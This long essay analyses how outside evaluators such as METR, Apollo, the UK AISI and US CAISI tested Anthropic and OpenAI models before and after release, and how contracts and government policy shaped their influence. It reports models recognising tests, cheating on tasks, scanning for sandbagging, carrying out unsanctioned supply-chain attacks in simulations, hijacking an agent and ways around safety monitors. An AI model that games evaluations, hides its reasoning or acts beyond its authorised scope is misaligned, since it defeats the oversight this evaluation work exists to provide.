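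A LessWrong essay, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, criticises Anthropic for treating Apollo's result as a "non-event" and burying it as a procedural footnote. The charge of burying it is unfair, since the card gives Apollo's statement its own subsection and says that the work was inconclusive. But the essay is mostly right that Anthropic treated the result as a non-event. Five days after the launch, Anthropic published a risk report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to METR's summary (2026), Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment, which drew partly on "external testing", had found no evidence of dangerous and coherent goals. AISI's tests give that claim some support, but Apollo had asked people not to use its tests as evidence for such claims.

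Anthropic had its own evidence about test recognition, the problem that had stopped Apollo. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with recognising a test, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, such as cooperation with harmful system prompts. Anthropic concluded that even a much less suspicious Opus 4.6 would behave substantially better than Opus 4.1, an earlier model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that test recognition wasn't distorting the results much yet, but he expected future models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

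This was a reasonable basis for the release, but it left the public relying on the developer's word about a question an outsider had been unable to answer. In its 2026 post with the auditing group AVERI, Apollo Research asks developers to give outside evaluators the same means of suppressing test recognition that their own staff have, along with access to the model's raw reasoning and internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it. Reading the reasoning alone may not be enough to detect test recognition. Apollo cites Anthropic's study of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which found unspoken signs of test recognition in 6.5% of cases and explicit remarks in only 0.8%.

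Apollo's page, as it stood on 6 August 2026, lists no Claude model after Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had published system cards for later models, including Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and still reported "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Opus 4.8. Apollo continued to test models from OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI later named it as one of its embedded evaluators. The gap doesn't prove that Apollo and Anthropic fell out. Apollo's list also omits Opus 4.5, which predates the inconclusive test, and in May 2026 Apollo wrote that it had been working with all the frontier developers on pre-deployment evaluations. The gap also doesn't show whether Anthropic stopped asking, Apollo declined, or the two did work that neither has published.

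## gpt-oss and GPT-5: paid testers, method reviewers and their contracts

In the first week of August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss and gave outside evaluators a different role in each release. Customers used GPT-5, the new flagship, through OpenAI's servers, so the company could still add a filter or withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. gpt-oss was a pair of smaller models whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI couldn't recall downloaded copies, so it had to test for what other people might later do to the models.

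### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

The main worry was that someone would fine-tune gpt-oss to remove its refusals and then train it further in biology or hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this themselves. They rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch.

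A result at the High level would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before release, and it is hard to see which safeguards would still have worked after the training its researchers had just done.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws, to criticise the method rather than repeat the experiment. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and could question the researchers for an hour. METR (2025) adds that they saw transcripts of test runs. The results and transcripts came from o4-mini, an older model on which OpenAI had tried the method first. The reviewers could therefore still influence the experiment on gpt-oss, but they had to comment on the method before seeing its results for that model.

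OpenAI asked only for recommendations that would improve the tests or add new ones, concerned catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The time limit made sense for a company preparing a launch, but it ruled out advice that would have required a longer delay.

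### What OpenAI did with the advice

The reviewers made 22 recommendations over several weeks. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 of the 22, and these also went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The adoption figures are approximate because the reported counts are inconsistent. METR understood OpenAI to have adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's table lists only eight as adopted. The ninth may be one that METR considers only partly addressed. The total of 12 highly urgent recommendations is also too high, because METR marked six and the other reviewers made only five recommendations of any kind, which allows at most 11.

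OpenAI changed a test called ProtocolQA after METR recommended further checks on its reliability. In this test, the model must find and fix a serious error in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3, a model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests, so ProtocolQA mattered a lot in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR reports that an earlier version had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also added a new test, based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own work and that were not available online. gpt-oss stayed below the expert baselines on both tests. The correction lowered ProtocolQA scores, so if it affected the release decision at all, it did so by making the model look safer.

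METR also recommended training the model on material closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. METR lists this as a response to its advice, but Wallace and colleagues attribute it to their early experiments, in which models lagged furthest behind experts at finding such errors. Both accounts may be true, but OpenAI might well have added the data without METR's advice.

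OpenAI explains in an appendix to the model card why it declined three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test to use best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from doing it on the rest.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI thought that dropping it would leave a major gap.
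- A third asked OpenAI to estimate how much an attacker would gain by using gpt-oss for the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

METR's main unresolved complaint was about the threshold for classifying a model as High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model must exceed, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share them or explain how it had chosen them, so the reviewers could improve the tests without being able to check the thresholds.

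METR published its review on 23 October, more than two months after the release. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. But such comparisons are some of the best evidence of what a reviewer achieved. This one concerned the request for clear criteria that OpenAI had only partly met.

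SecureBio also ran its own tests of gpt-oss and found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest freely available competitor it could use at the time, but was less reliable than o3. Two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio finished. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them internally and concluded that it would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An outside group had therefore checked only part of the argument that similar models were already available.

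The Safety Advisory Group found that gpt-oss-120b was below High even after the hostile training. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. There is no sign that the outside reviewers' advice changed the model, its safeguards or the launch date, so their review gets the lowest grade.

### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5 itself over three weeks and could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. According to OpenAI's summary in the GPT-5 system card, METR thought it unlikely that the model could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, seriously mislead or sabotage its developers, or survive and spread on its own. METR also estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3.

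These scores would mean little if GPT-5 had deliberately underperformed. METR used another AI model to search 789 test runs for signs of this and found no clear evidence. But when METR's staff read some of GPT-5's reasoning, they found that it sometimes said it was being tested, and once correctly identified the METR task it was working on.

METR asked OpenAI for assurances about matters METR couldn't observe. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide its reasoning. It also said it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance, and of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence in its findings.

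When METR used the same approach on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it was assuming OpenAI's answers were true and had not verified them. An outside assessment that depends on such answers is only partly independent. The answers are still useful, because an employee can more easily contradict a specific written assurance than a general promise that the model is safe.

METR also thought it had received access too late, because the dangers it was studying could arise as soon as OpenAI's staff used the model or someone stole it. According to OpenAI, METR said that if it had found a serious problem, the best time to act would already have passed. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the public launch.

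OpenAI reviewed METR's public report before publication. In a LessWrong comment, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that, as a result, METR had left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to the interim report. He wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR had not intended the report as robust formal oversight. The missing checklist details matter most, because METR's conclusions partly depend on OpenAI's answers and outsiders can read only a summary of them.

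METR's work on GPT-5 also gets the lowest grade. FAR.AI, a research group that attacked the model's safeguards, may have had more effect. It found several partial weaknesses and a possible way around OpenAI's monitoring, though that attack made the model's answers much worse. OpenAI wrote that it was acting on some of these findings and would strengthen the system after launch. If it did, FAR.AI's work reached the second grade, a changed safeguard, though only after customers had the model.

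### Testing time

Published testing times are hard to compare because the work varies so much. More than 100 outside red teamers used successive versions of GPT-4o over several months in 2024, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs on o3, released in April 2025, but a list of names doesn't show how thorough they could be. On GPT-5, METR had three weeks, FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week, and 19 biology specialists looked for ways around the safeguards over ten days.

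Even the exact length of an evaluation can be misleading. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks in November 2025 and published a log of the work. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on the 7th, and learned on the 11th that the second was final. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th, only two days after hearing about the bug.

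The UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, but other information on testing times in 2026 is patchy. METR (2026) describes its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which included the final checkpoint, a version with fewer restrictions and the raw reasoning, but does not say how long testing lasted. This is too little evidence to show whether testing times are getting shorter overall.

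More time might not have made METR's measurement of Sol reliable, because the model cheated so often. METR estimated that Sol could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It considered neither figure robust. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied. METR has to rely more on the developer's measurements as its own become less reliable.

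In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to say whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models, or testing safeguards. They should also report the model's tools, how much computing they allowed, and any cheating, refusals or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI gives the example of METR's test of GPT-5.4, where the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six once METR excluded the cheating. If a model is still improving when it reaches the computing limit, evaluators should call the score a lower bound.

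This is good technical advice. In the guide, OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline with Codex, its coding agent. That prevents an unfairly weak test, though Codex isn't always the stronger option. METR's preliminary tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggested that the model did significantly worse with Codex than with METR's own set-up. OpenAI does not ask evaluators to report how many days they had the model, and the guide does not cover their right to publish an unwelcome result.

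### The contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI addressed that right when it published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement, since some refer to a "Supplier" and one to a "Researcher". A particular tester may therefore not have all the rights below.

Anything a supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products or research through the work is confidential, as are the supplier's own results and the terms of the agreement. The supplier may use this information only to do the work for OpenAI and may not disclose it. These restrictions don't apply to information that is already public, that the supplier already had, or that it lawfully got from someone else.

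**Ownership.** Either the supplier "retains" the right to use its results for research and teaching, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. In both cases, the supplier may not use the results commercially under this clause. The "licenses back" wording suggests that OpenAI owns what the tester produces under some agreements. OpenAI left out the start of the clause, which would probably state who owns the results.

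A supplier must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. An unreleased model's outputs are confidential, as is anything the supplier made using the model. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the supplier's proposed publication date, and this definition applies separately to each version and snapshot.

The researcher agreement is looser. It lets researchers publish noncommercial research without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Confidentiality also ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

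OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results, but it makes this promise in the accompanying post, not in the excerpts. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but a tester that wants to be hired again still has a reason not to annoy the client. METR takes no payment, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which OpenAI would count as compensation.

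### An alarming result before launch

If a tester discovers ten days before launch that a new OpenAI model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it can tell its contacts at OpenAI and urge them to delay. The excerpts don't require those contacts to reply or to pass the warning to the CEO.

Without written approval, the tester may not announce the finding or warn another evaluator, a journalist or, on its own initiative, a regulator. The excerpts contain no exception for a danger to the public. The researcher agreement allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, so an authority with the power to demand the result could get it, but the tester must try to limit such disclosures and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. These clauses don't protect a tester who volunteers the result, though a whistleblower law might.

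It is less clear whether the tester could go to OpenAI's board, as Nathan Labenz did over GPT-4. Directors are part of the company, so telling them may not count as telling others. But Labenz first asked friends in the field for advice, and these terms would forbid a tester from sharing confidential findings with friends.

After the launch, a tester under the researcher agreement could repeat the experiment on the public model and publish without approval if the research is noncommercial. A supplier would apparently still need written approval. But even the researcher might be unable to reproduce the result, because it may have come from a version without safeguards, from reasoning that customers can't see, or from a checkpoint that OpenAI later changed. If OpenAI's terms had applied to Apollo's review of the early Claude Opus 4 checkpoint, Apollo would have needed permission to publish its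 advice even after the final model was on sale.

If OpenAI cancelled the release and used the model only internally, the finding could stay secret even longer. A researcher might be free to speak after the two-year limit, unless the information was a trade secret. Yet METR had worried about this situation with GPT-5, where the model is already dangerous before any customer can use it.

### The case for OpenAI's control

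OpenAI argues that nondisclosure agreements let it show testers information it could not otherwise share, and that it reviews their publications to protect secrets and check facts. Access to a model without safeguards also calls for strict security. OpenAI offers payment because the field needs stable funding. METR largely accepts the argument about secrecy. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check for accidental disclosures, and welcomed the chance to try these evaluations without the friction of formal oversight.

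But METR had only an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would review the report to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. In the same report, it warns that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust oversight. METR repeated the warning for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Publication rights became openly disputed that year.

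OpenAI's reasons justify a right to remove secrets, but not an unlimited right to refuse publication. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit its grounds for refusing. Checking facts can also easily turn into arguing about a finding. A narrower clause could let OpenAI cut technical details but guarantee the tester's right to publish its overall conclusion, such as advice against release. OpenAI could object that even one sentence might reveal an unannounced model or help attackers know what to look for. That objection is serious before launch but much weaker once the model is public.

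## Government institutes that test models before release

OpenAI's contract terms bar private testers from reporting an alarming result to the authorities on their own initiative. The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI are government bodies, so officials can learn of such a result before the public does. But both institutes get unreleased models through voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to provide one. Anthropic declined to give AISI a model in September 2026.

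### How the institutes get access

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI is, and it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart. The US institute, then also called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, said the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024 and published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and a longer technical report.

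The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

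NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. It doesn't mention any power to demand a change or postpone a launch, or say who decides whether CAISI may publish a result. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). In April 2026 the administration forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

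### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The best evidence that the institutes changed a product comes from ChatGPT Agent, a system OpenAI released in July 2025 that can operate websites and other software for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two security flaws that the team found. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, and this attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

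OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. OpenAI doesn't say when it received the report, but its account suggests that customers already had the product. CAISI's work therefore falls under the second grade, a changed safeguard, and didn't affect the launch.

AISI started earlier, in May 2025, when it began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of those safeguards, models that rarely refused, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off some protections so AISI could test the others separately. The teams met about once a week. AISI looked for attacks that would work on any biological question, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again.

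AISI's testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI corrected faults in the product, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous content). It also fixed settings that had let harmful material through without triggering moderation. By the end, AISI thought the whole system was substantially stronger. Its testers could still find attacks that worked generally, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

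OpenAI doesn't say when it made each fix. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so some fixes may have come after one or both. But OpenAI was already strengthening prototypes in response to AISI's attacks, and the two met roughly weekly for three months before GPT-5, so OpenAI almost certainly made some of the changes before that launch. AISI's work also gets the second grade, and in this case the change probably reached customers on launch day.

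The evidence of influence is better than it was for GPT-4's red team, because OpenAI links particular kinds of fixes to particular findings. NIST also wrote that the companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work. OpenAI's other campaigns, which took more than 5,000 hours, might have found some of the same flaws. But AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and work without getting its accounts banned, so it could find failures that outsiders without those privileges would have struggled to find.

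OpenAI had every reason to fix all of these flaws, and could do so without delaying a launch. The work therefore shows that a government institute can be very useful to a developer, but not that it can get the developer to act on a finding it would rather ignore.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access, and its task was to find out whether the model really was a leap in hacking ability. AISI was well placed to do this because it had been tracking such abilities since 2023.

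AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within a week of the announcement, calling the model a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated company had no security staff watching for intruders, as The Decoder noted in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended network.

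In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation that no model had finished before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Test results for a model in limited release can therefore go out of date in a month if the developer keeps improving it.

The limited release was Anthropic's own choice, and there is no record that AISI asked for it. A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also suggests that AISI's results didn't determine who got access. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that AISI found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete one of its full attack simulations. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, relays the sceptics' point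 that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests but had a very different launch. The two companies were free to draw different conclusions from similar results. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview get the lowest grade, "no recorded effect", though they gave governments and companies an independent check on Anthropic's claims within days.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, starting with a limited group of organisations. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cyberattacks. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), the company delayed public access and tightened its internal controls because of its own rating.

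AISI tested Astra before the release, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published its finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks involve tampering with software that other people will later install.

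The finding appears to conflict with OpenAI's claim on the day of the release that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's system card supported that claim with a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own offices, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, since a model might behave better in everyday programming and worse in a hacking exercise where it can attack something outside its assignment. But customers who read OpenAI's summary in the first three weeks after the release had only the favourable result.

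It would help to know when AISI ran this evaluation and when it told OpenAI the result. If OpenAI had the result before 3 September, it released the model anyway and left customers with a more favourable impression than the result supported. If AISI finished later, its early access didn't produce this finding in time to inform the release decision. Either way, the case would stay at the lowest grade, because nobody has credited AISI with Astra's delay or the limits on its use. CAISI had stopped issuing reports by then, so any findings it made about Astra are unpublished.

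### Washington takes control of the testing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order requires agencies to design a classified test of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The arrangement also includes nondisclosure requirements, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

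The US administration finalised the details of its voluntary tests in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but still hadn't published them by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). So the public can't check what participating developers agree to, or whether the testers are ever allowed to report what they find.

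A week after the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. The White House also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI's staff continued to test models internally.

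The pause had not ended by November. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the institute, now called CAISSI, had no permanent head and was still not publishing. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics feared that politicians would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others thought being close to the president might bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, but even with more influence inside the White House, the institute would be of little use to outsiders if it couldn't publish.

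OpenAI wants CAISI to be stronger. It lobbied officials to preserve the institute's role and has called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's acceptance of government evaluators is real, but it also serves the company's interests. OpenAI presents the proposal as part of a single national system, which it would presumably find easier to deal with than different rules in each state.

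Washington's control soon affected the British institute too. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete said that no organisation outside the US had access. Later that month, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

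In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official explained that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable concern about models with strong hacking abilities, and AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests. The official also said the policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI was still able to test Astra before release, so the policy may only mean that the US government tests models first. But if the US review takes up most of the time before a launch, AISI will have little time for its own tests.

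### The order that took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed his voluntary scheme, the government used a compulsory power against Anthropic. The company had just released Mythos 5 to a small group and Fable 5, a more restricted version, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

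The evidence behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's account in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. CAISI was no longer publishing, so the public learned its opinion from Anthropic.

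The Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. He also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reported.

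This case reaches the fourth grade, the power to block a release, but the Commerce Department holds that power, not CAISI. There is no public sign that CAISI asked for the order, and it may have helped get the models back online. The Amazon report may not have been the only reason for such a severe response, because the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

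Still, a developer that turns down METR risks some bad publicity, while one that turns down the US government has to consider what happened to Fable 5. OpenAI also linked a delay in GPT-5.6's full public launch that June to the US government. A private evaluator's contract gives it no comparable power. But the institutes can't direct this power, and AISI has none of it. When Cairncross's office asked developers to keep their models from AISI, Anthropic appears to have complied, so fewer outsiders tested Mythos 5.1 because of US pressure.

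## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and its four-company assessment

In August 2025, METR began reviewing Anthropic's written argument that the models it had already released posed little risk. In this kind of review, the evaluator checks whether the developer has described its evidence correctly and whether that evidence supports the conclusion. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, produce new evidence by running experiments on models and reporting the results.

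The drawback is that the reviewer works mostly from what the developer chooses to hand over.

METR splits a risk report into its main claims. For each claim, it judges whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees. It labels its objections minor, significant or critical, and only a critical one is likely to change the report's main conclusion. METR can therefore accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it, as it did in May 2026.

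METR published five of these reviews in just over a year, on the dates listed in METR's *Updates*.

| Review published | What METR reviewed | Main released model | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Five months |
| 12 March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Five weeks |
| 8 May 2026 | February risk report, section on automated research | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Three months |
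| 20 October 2026 | August risk report, section on misalignment | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Four months |
| 5 November 2026 | August risk report, section on automated research | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Almost five months |

None of these reviews could affect whether or when customers first got the model. A review after release can still lead the company to correct its argument, tighten the safeguards on a model in use or train the next model differently. In an extreme case, the company could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

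### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described their report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. They asked whether Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 might act on its own in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting the training data of future models. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

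Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft on 20 August, with the planned cuts marked. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also shared its internal reviewers' critique, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo about the early checkpoint that Apollo had advised against deploying.

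METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5, and this time it tried to verify the answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is sound because Anthropic couldn't easily coordinate its employees' answers.

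METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its risk report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can arise when a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions. The model may then keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which makes its chain of thought less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

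An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. The main remaining disagreement was about what METR calls "instinctual" reasoning. Opus 4 might have learned to misbehave without spelling out its reasons, and Anthropic's tests could then miss the problem. METR thought this was unlikely in such a limited model and agreed that the risk was low.

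Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR judged them small and reasonable. It found that the only ones that mattered to its assessment covered how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public what kind of information it had shared on these points. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

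The review gets the lowest grade for its effect on the release of Opus 4. It may have influenced later models, since METR had recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought. METR called the steps Anthropic then proposed promising, but doesn't claim that its advice led to those steps.

### Two reviews of Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage reports for future frontier models because it expected them to approach its threshold for autonomous AI research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026. METR received the unredacted version the same day, so the public could read Anthropic's case a month before METR's opinion.

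METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes an exchange of more than two dozen questions. In one answer, Anthropic explained in more detail how it had used AI to scan its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

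In another answer, Anthropic disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised risk report on 3 March. The revision resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic had assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR had replied that other stages of training might produce them too. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended the first review, which lets readers see which objections Anthropic addressed only after METR raised them.

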